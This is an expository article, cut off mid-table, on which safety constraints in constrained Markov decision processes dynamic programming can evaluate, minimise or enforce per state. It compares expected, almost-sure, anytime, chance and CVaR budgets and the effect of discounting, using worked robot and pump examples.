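# Which Safety Constraints Dynamic Programming Can Enforce in Reinforcement Learning

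## Constrained decision problems and three tasks for dynamic programming

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a control program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep a separate signal, the cost, within a budget. The cost might stand for fuel, wear on a machine or collisions.

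Dynamic programming is a method for planning many steps ahead. It starts from the last decision and works backwards, one state at a time, which avoids comparing whole plans. The *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* credits Bellman with the systematic study of the method, though several authors used it in the 1940s and early 1950s. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use the same backward equations and estimate their terms from experience.

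Whether dynamic programming can keep a cost within a budget depends on what the budget limits, such as the average cost over many runs or the total cost of every single run. A common claim is that it depends instead on whether costs are discounted, meaning that later costs count for less than earlier ones. Testing that claim requires distinguishing three things that "dynamic programming can handle this constraint" may mean.

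### States, actions and the Bellman equation

The *state* $s$ describes the agent's situation at one step, and the *action* $a$ is what the agent does there. The agent then receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A *run* is one passage through the process, from step 1 to the last step $H$.

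A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) sets out the usual classes of policy, which differ in the information they use. A behaviour policy may use the whole history of states and actions, a Markov policy uses only the current state and the time, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Any of these may randomise among actions, and a policy that does not is called deterministic. Ordinary dynamic programming yields Markov policies, which may lack the information needed to enforce a limit that depends on the past.

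The value $V^\pi_h(s)$ of a policy is the reward it earns on average from step $h$ onwards, starting in state $s$. For a deterministic policy that takes action $a$ in $s$, the value satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi_h(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi_{h+1}(s'), \qquad V^\pi_{H+1} = 0.$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor; with $\gamma = 1$ a late reward counts as much as an early one. To find the best policy rather than the value of a given one, the planner puts a maximum over actions in front:

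$$V^*_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_{h+1}(s') \Big].$$

Suppose a warehouse robot has two steps left, and $\gamma = 1$. In step 1 it can take the left aisle, for an immediate reward of 1, and it then finds a full shelf or an empty one with probability 1/2 each. Or it can take the right aisle, which brings no immediate reward but always leads to a full shelf. In step 2 the robot can unload a full shelf for a reward of 4, or tidy an empty one for a reward of 1, or do nothing for 0. The calculation begins at the end:

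$$V^*_2(\text{full}) = \max(4, 0) = 4, \qquad V^*_2(\text{empty}) = \max(1, 0) = 1.$$

With these two numbers, the left aisle is worth $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 3.5$ and the right aisle $0 + 4 = 4$. The robot should go right, even though going left gives a larger immediate reward. A search through whole plans would have to compare eight of them (two actions in each of three states), while the backward calculation took three comparisons. This gap grows quickly with the number of states and steps.

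This works because the best action at the full shelf doesn't depend on which aisle the robot came through or on what it would have done at an empty shelf. A budget can break either condition. If the robot has a fixed amount of fuel for each run, the best action at the shelf depends on how much it burned in the aisle. If fuel use only has to average a certain amount over many runs, the robot can use more at full shelves if it uses less at empty ones.

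### Adding a cost and a budget

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a budget $B$ that the policy must respect. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^\pi \le B,$$

where $C^\pi$ is some summary of the costs that policy $\pi$ incurs. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the model from Altman's work of 1999, which is the standard reference. *ACPO* (2023) traces it further back, to Manne in 1960 and to Hordijk and Kallenberg in 1979. It is still the usual starting point: Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build their whole account of the field on it.

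Authors define constrained MDPs differently. For Chen and colleagues, a constrained MDP limits only the *expected* cost. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the summary $C^\pi$ open and treats it as one of three parts of the problem, along with the process and the budget. This wider definition is more useful for comparing constraints because it keeps the process fixed while the limit changes. It also allows several types of limit at once. In McMahan's example, a self-driving vehicle looks for the quickest route under a limit on fuel that holds at all times, a limit on average CO2 and a limit on the probability of excessive wear.

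### Types of constraint

In the table below, $c_h$ is the cost of step $h$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ and $\mathbb{P}_\pi$ are the average and the probability over all runs of policy $\pi$. The expected, almost-sure, anytime and chance constraints follow McMahan, and the instantaneous constraint follows Wachi and colleagues. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) constraint follows *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015).

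| Constraint | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h\big] \le B$ | The total cost, averaged over all runs, stays within the budget. |
| Almost-sure | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h \le B\big] = 1$ | Every possible run ends with its total cost within the budget. |
| Anytime | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\sum_{h=1}^{t} c_h \le B\big] = 1$ for every $t \le H$ | The running total stays within the budget at every step of every run. |
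| Instantaneous | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c_h \le B] = 1$ for every $h \le H$ | No single step costs more than the limit. |
| Chance | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h > B\big] \le \delta$ | The probability that a run exceeds the budget is at most $\delta$. |
| CVaR | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h\big) \le B$ | The total cost, averaged over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of runs, stays within the budget. |
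| History-dependent | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_h,a_h)\big] \le B$ | The average total stays within the budget, and the cost of a step depends on what happened before it. |

A policy can satisfy some of these constraints and violate others. For example, suppose the budget is 0.5 and a policy has ten equally likely runs, nine with cost 0 and one with cost 5. The average cost is exactly 0.5, so the policy meets the expected constraint, but the one bad run violates the almost-sure constraint. The policy meets a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.1$, and would still meet it if the bad run had cost 500. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the CVaR is the average cost over the worst tenth of runs, which is 5, ten times the budget.

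The expected constraint is by far the most common in practice and the easiest to misread. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates it with a chemical process that must stay below a maximum temperature, and notes that the guarantee is only statistical, so single runs may overheat as long as the average over many runs is low enough.

Almost-sure and anytime constraints coincide when costs are never negative and carry no discount, because the running total can then only rise and the last total is the largest. They come apart when the agent can earn cost back, for instance by refuelling. A run with costs of 1 and then −1 ends at 0, within a budget of 0.5, but it stood at 1 halfway through. (McMahan also defines anytime versions of the expected and chance constraints. The bare word "anytime" usually refers to the version that holds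 on every run.)

Wachi and colleagues give several variants of the instantaneous constraint. In one, the limit may change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. Another limits only the *expected* cost of each step. This variant behaves quite differently because all the states the agent might be in at step $h$ share a single limit.

A chance constraint can use a set of unsafe states instead of a budget, with $\delta$ as the largest acceptable probability of ever entering one. This differs from a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is an expected constraint with a cost of 1 per visit. A run that visits unsafe states three times counts three times toward the expected number of visits, but only once toward the probability that the chance constraint limits.

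For the CVaR, Chow and colleagues use the definition

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\nu} \Big\{ \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\nu)^+\big] \Big\},$$

where $Z$ is the total cost of a run and $(Z-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which it exceeds the level $\nu$, or zero if it does not. The minimum lies at the level that a run stays at or below with probability $\alpha$. Dividing the average excess by $1-\alpha$ spreads it over the bad runs only, and adding $\nu$ turns the excess back into a cost.

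A constraint is history-dependent when the present state and action do not determine whether a step is harmful. For example, entering a hospital ward is harmful only if a robot has not passed the disinfection station. Wachi and colleagues mention that such rules can be written in formal languages such as linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) reports an experiment in which a policy given only the current state could not fully comply with a constraint of this type.

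Any of the totals in the table can also be discounted, so that later costs count for less, by replacing $c_h$ with $\gamma^{h-1} c_h$. Whether to discount is a separate choice from which summary of the costs must stay within the budget. Wachi and colleagues discount the costs in both the expected and the almost-sure constraint, and McMahan discounts in neither. Chow and colleagues discount in their CVaR problem, because financial applications put more weight on current costs, but not in their chance-constrained problem, because in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one. They add that both analyses work with or without discounting.

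### Evaluating, minimising, enforcing

The least demanding thing dynamic programming might do with a cost is to *evaluate* it. The policy is given, and the task is to compute what it costs. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this as computing the value of a given policy by a Bellman equation. For an expected total cost the equation looks just like the one for reward:

$$C^\pi_h(s) = c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, C^\pi_{h+1}(s').$$

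Dynamic programming might also *minimise* the cost, which means finding the lowest-cost policy regardless of reward. For an expected total cost, it is enough to put a minimum over actions in front of the right-hand side.

*Per-state enforcement* is a stronger demand. Here the agent maximises reward under the limit, and does so by choices made state by state. More precisely, there has to be a set $A_h(s)$ of allowed actions for each state and step, which the planner can fix without reference to the past or to the choices on other branches, such that the equation

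$$V_h(s) = \max_{a \in A_h(s)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') \Big]$$

yields the best of all policies that respect the limit. Where the limit refers to the past, adding a variable to the state, such as the amount already spent, can sometimes restore this form.

A method that can evaluate a cost cannot necessarily minimise it. One example is the variance of the total cost, which some financial applications limit. A planner can compute this variance for a given policy by working backwards with two numbers per state, the mean of the remaining cost and the mean of its square. But suppose a coin toss leads either to a state where the total cost is 10 for certain, or to a state where the agent chooses between a certain cost of 0 and an even gamble between 8 and 12. The certain 0 minimises the variance from that second state (0 against 4) but not from the start, where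 it gives totals of 10 and 0 with equal probability and a variance of 25, while the gamble gives a variance of 2.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) study this gap in general in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*. They treat computing and optimising as separate problems, and prove that dynamic programming can exactly optimise only generalised means, which are averages taken after applying a fixed function to each total. It can still evaluate other summaries approximately. Their setting has a finite number of steps and no discounting, so the gap does not come from discounting.

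Being able to minimise a cost does not guarantee that dynamic programming can enforce a limit on it at each state. Expected cost is the important example. It passes both of the easier tests, but McMahan observes that whether a policy meets the limit depends on the costs of all the branches, not only the current one. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) had already described problems with limits on expected frequencies in which the only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the plan has reached.

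*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) presents an algorithm for general constraints, "not only constraints which satisfy the recursive Bellman equation". In the paper, the constraints that satisfy the equation are those on discounted sums, and the main example of one that does not is a limit on the mean cost per step. The recursion is needed to train a critic, the part of the algorithm that learns to estimate values, so the distinction concerns the task of evaluation. It does not imply that an agent can keep to a discounted budget by choosing separately in each state. The paper's algorithm adjusts a single penalty on cost for the whole policy, and the paper mentions per-state constraints as a different category from discounted sums.

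### A robot and two corridors

A very small problem is enough to try out most of these constraints. A robot starts in corridor Y or corridor Z, with probability 1/2 each. It sees which corridor it is in, then chooses once between going slowly and taking a short cut. The short cut has a cost of 1 in either corridor (perhaps because it passes close to people), but it is worth more in Z. The budget is 0.5.

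| Corridor | Probability | Go slowly | Take the short cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1/2 | reward 0, cost 0 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Z | 1/2 | reward 0, cost 0 | reward 3, cost 1 |

A policy for this robot consists of two numbers, the probability $y$ of taking the short cut in Y and the probability $z$ of taking it in Z. Under an expected constraint the problem reads

$$\max_{0 \le y,\, z \le 1} \; \tfrac12 y + \tfrac32 z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12 y + \tfrac12 z \le 0.5.$$

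An almost-sure constraint keeps the same objective but requires every run possible under the policy to cost at most 0.5. Each run contains only one choice, so there are no early and late costs for a discount factor to weight differently.

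## Which cumulative costs can be computed recursively, and what discounting adds

When a run has many steps, a discount factor affects both the cumulative cost that the budget limits and how a planner computes it. Algorithm designers often discount by default. For example, *SGPC* (2026) and *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) each present a new algorithm and define the cost to be limited as an expected discounted sum over an infinite run.

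### A discounted cost over an endless run

Let $t$ count the steps of such a run from 0, and take a policy $\pi$ that always chooses the same action $a = \pi(s)$ in state $s$. Its expected discounted cost from $s$ is

$$C^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The first term is the immediate cost. Every later term contains at least one factor $\gamma$, and once that factor is taken outside, what remains is the discounted cost of a run that starts in the next state. Hence

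$$C^\pi(s) = c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, C^\pi(s').$$

This is the evaluation equation for a finite run, with the step index removed. There is no last step for the planner to start from, and the unknown $C^\pi$ appears on both sides. The planner can instead guess a cost for every state, substitute the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results. The rule that turns one set of guesses into the next is called the *Bellman operator*.

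The repetition works because each round brings any two sets of guesses closer together. If the guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state, then after one round they differ in each state by $\gamma$ times an average of the old differences, because the immediate costs cancel when one set is subtracted from the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that averaging can't enlarge the biggest entry, so the new guesses differ by at most $\gamma d$. An operator that shrinks all gaps by a fixed factor is called a *contraction*.

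The equation therefore has only one bounded solution, and the guesses approach it from any starting point. If there were two bounded solutions, the operator would leave both unchanged, so the gap $d$ between them would satisfy $d \le \gamma d$, which is possible only for $d = 0$. To see the convergence, suppose a pump leaks one unit at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$. The equation is then $C = 1 + 0.9\,C$, and its solution is 10. Starting from 0, the iteration gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on; starting from 50, it gives 46, 42.4 and so on. In both cases the distance to 10 shrinks by a tenth in each round.

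The argument survives when the planner minimises the cost, because the minima of two lists of numbers differ by no more than the largest difference between matching entries. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the speed. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the solution, the iteration needs at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \log \frac{\text{initial gap}}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds, however many states there are. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs between 0 and 1, no total exceeds 100, and about 920 rounds are enough to get from a guess of 0 to within 0.01. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 100, is the *effective horizon*, a rough measure of how far ahead costs still matter.

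### Dropping the discount

With $\gamma = 1$ the argument fails, since a gap of $d$ may not shrink. But the argument isn't needed if the run has a last step $H$. No cost is incurred after that step, so $C_{H+1} = 0$ in every state, and a single backward pass computes all the other costs exactly.

The cost now depends on the step as well as the state. Suppose the leaking pump loses 1 unit per step, and a repair costs 3 and immediately stops the leak. The repair is worth it with ten steps left, when the leak would lose 10 units, but not with two steps left, when it would lose only 2. The planner therefore has to include the step in the state. *e-COP* (2024), which develops an algorithm for constrained problems with finite runs, notes that a stationary policy may be far from optimal in these problems. It adds that finite runs are not simply a special case of discounted endless ones, because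 their costs can change from step to step.

The undiscounted total may be infinite in an endless run. A pump that leaks at every step and one that leaks at every hundredth step both lose an infinite amount, so a budget on the total can't distinguish them.

Even when the expected total cost is finite, the Bellman equation may have more than one solution. Suppose entering an unsafe state costs 1 and ends the run, and everything else costs 0. The expected total cost is then the probability of entering an unsafe state. If a robot's policy is to wait forever in a safe state, the equation for that state is $v = v$, which every number satisfies. The true probability is 0, the least solution that is a valid probability. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) states more generally that the probability of reaching a set of states is the least solution of the Bellman equation, and that other solutions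 can exist.

These extra solutions can mislead an algorithm. Suppose the robot may also cross a road, which leads to harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a goal where the run ends. The lowest achievable probability of harm satisfies

$$v = \min(v,\ 0.1),$$

and every number from 0 to 0.1 is a solution. Iteration from a guess of 0 stays at 0, which is correct because the robot can wait. From a guess of 1 it drops to 0.1 in the first round and stays there. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) explains that iteration from zero always converges to the least solution, and that the solution is unique if the process has no *end components*. These are sets of states in which some policy can keep the process forever, like the waiting state here. Algorithms for avoiding unsafe states therefore either start from zero or remove the end components first, for instance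 by merging each into a single state, as *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes.

The solution 0.1 is the lowest probability of harm among policies that are certain to end the run. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) shows that with non-negative, bounded costs per step, the lowest cost among such policies is the largest solution of the equation within a suitable class. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) adds that the undiscounted operator, though not a contraction in general, behaves like one if the iteration starts from the cost of a policy that is certain to reach the goal.

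A designer can make the solution unique in more than one way. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) suggests adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ to every zero cost. The equation becomes $v = \min(\varepsilon + v,\ 0.1)$, whose only finite solution is 0.1. Discounting instead gives $v = \min(\gamma v,\ 0.1)$, whose only solution is 0. Both changes make the iteration converge, but the added cost makes the robot cross and the discount lets it wait, so the designer still has to decide whether waiting forever is acceptable.

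Discounting can be understood as a chance that the run ends. *Proper Policies* points out that discounted problems are special cases of undiscounted problems with a terminal state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted cost equals the expected undiscounted cost of a run that has a 1% chance of stopping after each step. Such a run is certain to end under every policy, which removes the trouble with waiting.

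### The time-recursive condition

Over a finite run, the backward pass also works for costs that are not averages. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, calls a cost criterion *time-recursive* if the cost of every deterministic policy satisfies $C_{H+1} = 0$ and

$$C_h(s) = c_h(s,a) + f\Big(\big(P_h(s' \mid s,a),\ C_{h+1}(s')\big)_{s'}\Big),$$

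where $f$ combines the costs from the possible next states into one number. The function $f$ must be non-decreasing, so that a higher cost at a next state never lowers the cost now. Evaluating it must take time proportional to the number of states. (McMahan also requires $f$ to be infinite when any of its inputs is, and lets the policy depend on the full history. For a least-cost policy the current state and step are enough.)

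The condition covers the expected total, the worst total that any possible run can reach, and the highest running total, which the expected, almost-sure and anytime constraints respectively limit. For example, suppose a vehicle uses 2 units of fuel in the current step. In the next and last step, it gains either 3 units with probability 0.9 or 1 unit with probability 0.1, for a cost of −3 or −1.

| Quantity | Combining function $f$ | Cost in the example |
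|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $\sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, C_{h+1}(s')$ | $2 - 2.8 = -0.8$ |
| Worst total | $\max_{s'} C_{h+1}(s')$ over the possible $s'$ | $2 - 1 = 1$ |
| Highest running total | $\max\big(0,\ \max_{s'} C_{h+1}(s')\big)$ over the possible $s'$ | $2 + 0 = 2$ |

McMahan proves the worst-case formula by induction. The present cost is the same whatever happens next, so the worst run from here combines that cost with the worst continuation from any possible next state. The highest running total occurs either now or later. If it occurs now, nothing is added to the present cost, which is why the last row contains a 0.

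For any time-recursive cost, McMahan shows that backward induction finds a least-cost policy in $O(HS^2A)$ time, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. This is because the planner compares $A$ actions in each of $S$ states at each of $H$ steps, and evaluating each action involves up to $S$ next states. With 100 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions, backward induction takes about a billion operations, while there are $10^{100{,}000}$ deterministic Markov policies.

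This is correct because $f$ is required to be non-decreasing, so the lowest-cost continuation from each next state is also the best one when evaluated from an earlier state. The variance in the coin-toss example lacks this property, and discounting would not restore it, since it would only shrink the later totals by a common factor.

Discounting doesn't break the recursion for time-recursive costs either. Multiplying $f$ by $\gamma$ leaves it non-decreasing, and McMahan notes that the methods extend to discounted infinite-horizon problems. The update for a discounted worst-case total is a contraction, as it is for the discounted average, because neither a maximum nor an average can enlarge the largest gap between two estimates. So a discount doesn't determine whether a cost has a recursion that a planner can minimise.

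### Long-run average cost

For an endless run, a designer who doesn't want to favour early steps can limit the average cost per step:

$$g^\pi = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a wireless transmitter that should minimize its average power use while keeping the average delay below a limit.

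The average needs a recursion of its own. Any finite stretch of the run contributes nothing to $g^\pi$ in the limit, so the immediate cost drops out of the ordinary equation. The remedy is to record how much each state adds to the cost *above* the average. If this amount is $b(s)$, and the average is the same from every starting state, then

$$b(s) = c(s,a) - g^\pi + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s').$$

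If a pump leaks 1 unit with probability 0.2 in each step, independently of the past, its average leak per step is $g = 0.2$. If the planner sets $b = 0$ for a dry step, the equation gives $b = 1$ for a leaking one. Adding 5 to both values would solve it equally well, so the planner has to fix one of them. A limit on the mean cost per step therefore lacks only the discounted form of the Bellman recursion, although Tessler and colleagues use it as their example of a constraint without the recursion.

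A constrained MDP may have no optimal stationary policy when the constraint is on average cost. Kushwaha and colleagues, whose survey uses discounted visit frequencies, report that policies without memory suffice for constrained MDPs, but Yu and colleagues point out that this can fail for average costs. They study processes in which the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it leaves for good under every policy. Without constraints, such a process always has an optimal stationary policy.

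A small example shows why. A robot starts in a workshop, where each step of work earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. It can move to a room for resting, where each step has zero reward and zero cost. Moving between the rooms in either direction takes one step, with zero reward and a cost of 1. The average cost must not exceed 1/2. Since each unit of reward brings a unit of cost, no policy can earn more than 1/2 on average. The robot can reach 1/2 by choosing at the first step, with equal probability, either to stay in the workshop forever or to move to the other room and stay there. The average cost is then 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half. The robot can also reach 1/2 on every run by alternating between the rooms and staying a little longer each time, so that the fraction of steps spent moving approaches zero.

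A stationary policy can do neither, because it must leave the workshop with the same probability at every step. If this probability is zero, the average cost is 1. If it is positive, the robot either ends up resting forever, with an average reward of 0, or keeps moving back and forth at a steady rate, and each move uses up budget without earning reward. Making the moves rarer can bring the average reward arbitrarily close to 1/2, but no stationary policy attains it. Yu and colleagues therefore have to assume that an optimal stationary policy exists to measure how far a learner falls short of it.

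Their algorithm adds a variable $z$ to the state, which tracks the violation accumulated so far. It rises when a step makes the violation worse and falls when a step makes up for it. The algorithm then changes the reward to

$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the next value of $z$. The function $\Phi$ is zero while there is no accumulated violation, then rises as a quadratic up to a level $W$, and continues as a straight line with slope $\Lambda$. With $W = 10$ and $\Lambda = 2$, for instance, the first unit of violation reduces the reward by 0.1, the tenth by 1.9, and every further unit by 2. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is the ordinary reward minus $\Phi$ at the final $z$. A violation that the agent later makes up for thus has no lasting effect.

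A common alternative is to multiply the cost by a Lagrange multiplier and subtract the result from the reward, adjusting the multiplier as the algorithm learns. Each adjustment changes the reward and therefore all the values the planner has computed. With $z$ in the state, the multiplier can vary while the reward function stays fixed. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the shortfall in reward and the total violation after $T$ steps both grow roughly as $\sqrt T$, so the violation per step tends to zero. This long-run guarantee allows violations along the way. The extra variable also adds a lot of computation, since it has about four million possible values for $T = 10{,}000$.

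### Discounted budgets and the number of harms

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a harm after 500 steps has a weight of $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$. Twenty-five harms then count as about 0.16 of an immediate one. A planner that minimises discounted cost prefers a certain harm after 500 steps (0.0066) to a 1% chance of the same harm now (0.01). *ACPO* criticises discounted costs more generally for encouraging an algorithm to look for policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

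This problem matters in practice when an algorithm trains on discounted costs and someone else judges the result by counting harms. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated control tasks for comparing algorithms. The obvious score in such comparisons is the number of harms per run, which can rank policies very differently from a discounted sum. The table compares the two for runs of 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$.

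| When the harms happen | Expected number | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of the first 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 |
| With probability 0.025 in every step | 25 | 2.5 |
| With probability 0.25 in every step | 250 | 25 |
| One in each of the last 500 steps | 500 | 0.65 |

Suppose the designer wants at most 25 harms per run and uses 25 as the discounted budget. All four policies meet it, including the one with 500 harms. Lowering the budget to 2.5, the discounted sum of 25 evenly spread harms, would reject the policy with 250 harms. But it would still admit the one with 500, and it would also reject the policy whose 25 harms all come early.

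A strict enough discounted budget can guarantee that an undiscounted one is met. When costs are never negative, every harm in a run of $H$ steps is weighted by at least $\gamma^{H-1}$, so a discounted budget of $\gamma^{H-1}B$ keeps the expected number of harms within $B$. For the runs in the table, this budget would be about 0.001, and a single harm that was certain to occur in roughly the first 680 steps would exceed it. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the budget would be about 9.2, which is far more usable.

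*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) contains a lemma that suggests the same conclusion. The goal is to limit the probability that a course of treatment ever violates a constraint, and the paper uses a discounted cost as a substitute. The lemma states that this substitute is conservative if the discount factor is high enough and the horizon is short enough, with thresholds that depend on the acceptable risk.

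Raising $\gamma$ increases the bound on the number of rounds, which grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$. The discounted cost, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, approaches the long-run average as $\gamma$ approaches 1, under conditions that *ACPO* sets out, but *ACPO* reports that existing algorithms do poorly on average-cost problems even with a large discount factor. Its comparison on simulated control tasks includes CPO, a widely used algorithm for discounted constraints. CPO relies on a guarantee about how much a small change of policy can improve the reward, and the safety margin in that guarantee contains the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This factor is 198 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,998 at $\gamma = 0.999$, so the guarantee weakens as the discounted problem approaches the average one.

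With a budget of zero, the timing of harms doesn't matter. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses the fact that if costs are never negative, a policy with an expected discounted cost of zero never enters an unsafe state. Discounting gives every step a positive weight, however small, so the sum can be zero only if every cost is zero with probability 1. The paper notes that most earlier work sets positive budgets.

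Discounting is also harmless for some questions about whether an agent *can* reach safety. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) trains a backup policy that brings a robot as quickly as possible into a small region known to be safe, without passing through unsafe states. The robots move deterministically, so if arrival is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies this by $\gamma$, states from which the robot can arrive have positive value and all others have value 0. The discount changes the preferred route but not the set of states that allow arrival. With random movement, the discount can favour risk. For $\gamma = 0.99$, certain arrival after 100 steps is worth $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, less than an even chance of arriving in one step, which is worth about 0.50.

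### Checking a limit in every state

Even where a discounted cost measures the right thing, adding a limit can prevent the convergence that discounting provides. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an example with a single decision. An agent next to a hazard can move left, towards it, or right, away from it. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. If it gets away from the hazard, it reaches the goal in the next step with probability 0.3 and otherwise comes back. Each step reduces the reward by 1, so choosing left is always more rewarding because it tends to end the run sooner. The probability of hitting the hazard must not exceed 0.85.

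A natural method is to compute this probability for each action under the current policy, discard the actions that exceed the limit, and choose the most rewarding of the rest, but this can make the agent alternate between two policies forever. If the current policy is to go right, going left once and right thereafter has a hazard probability of 0.824, which is within the limit, so the agent switches to going left. Going left every time has a probability of 0.886, which exceeds the limit, so the agent must switch back to going right.

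Lee and colleagues discount the reward by 0.95 per step but not the hazard, because a discounted hazard would no longer be a probability. Discounting the hazard by the same factor would not help, because the two figures for going left would become 0.802 and 0.864, and the limit of 0.85 would still lie between them.

The contraction argument fails here because it compares two sets of estimates over the same actions, whereas in this method the allowed actions depend on the estimates. A small change in an estimated cost can therefore remove an action and make the reward jump. Discounting guarantees convergence once the planner has fixed the allowed actions in each state, but it provides no way to fix them when an action's cost depends on what the policy will do elsewhere.

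## Why an expected budget cannot be enforced state by state

For the robot with two corridors, the expected constraint $\tfrac12 y + \tfrac12 z \le 0.5$ simplifies to $y + z \le 1$. A short cut uses the same budget in either corridor, but it earns 3 in Z and 1 in Y. The best policy therefore always takes the short cut in Z and never in Y. Its expected reward is 1.5 and its expected cost is exactly 0.5.

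Suppose a planner instead applies the budget of 0.5 in each corridor separately. The robot may then take the short cut half the time in each, for an expected reward of $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 1$. The expected cost is still 0.5, so the robot loses a third of its reward without becoming safer on average.

The right limit in Y is $1 - z$, which depends on what the robot does in Z. If the short cut in Z earned only 0.5, the robot should take the one in Y instead, although nothing about Y would have changed. A list of allowed actions for each corridor can't express this dependence. The budget permits always taking the short cut in Y and never in Z, and it also permits the reverse, so both lists would have to include the short cut. But then the robot could take it in both corridors, and the expected cost of 1 would exceed the budget.

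The expected cost can be computed recursively. Working backwards under the best policy, the planner finds an expected cost of 0 in Y and 1 in Z, and hence 0.5 at the start. The budget limits only the expected cost at the start, and many pairs of corridor costs have the same average. Discounting does not make the two choices independent. If the robot needed one step to reach its corridor, a discount factor would multiply both costs by $\gamma$, and the constraint would become $y + z \le 1/\gamma$, which still limits only their sum.

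The best policy also lacks *time consistency*. A time-consistent plan that is optimal at the start is still optimal, for the same problem, in the states it reaches. A robot that started in Z with a budget of 0.5 could take the short cut only half of the time, so the plan is too risky there. In Y the plan earns nothing, but a robot that started there with the same budget could earn 0.5.

### Haviv's example

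In *On constrained Markov decision processes*, Haviv uses this failure to argue against expected constraints. In his example, a process starts in state $x$ and enters chain 1 with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves to state $y$, where the agent chooses between action $a$, which leads to chain 2, and action $b$, which leads to chain 3. Each chain is a group of states that the process never leaves once it enters, and some of those states are unsafe. The expected share of steps spent in unsafe states must not exceed 0.125.

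| | How the process gets there | Reward per step | Share of steps in unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | by chance, from $x$ | 0 | 0.2 |
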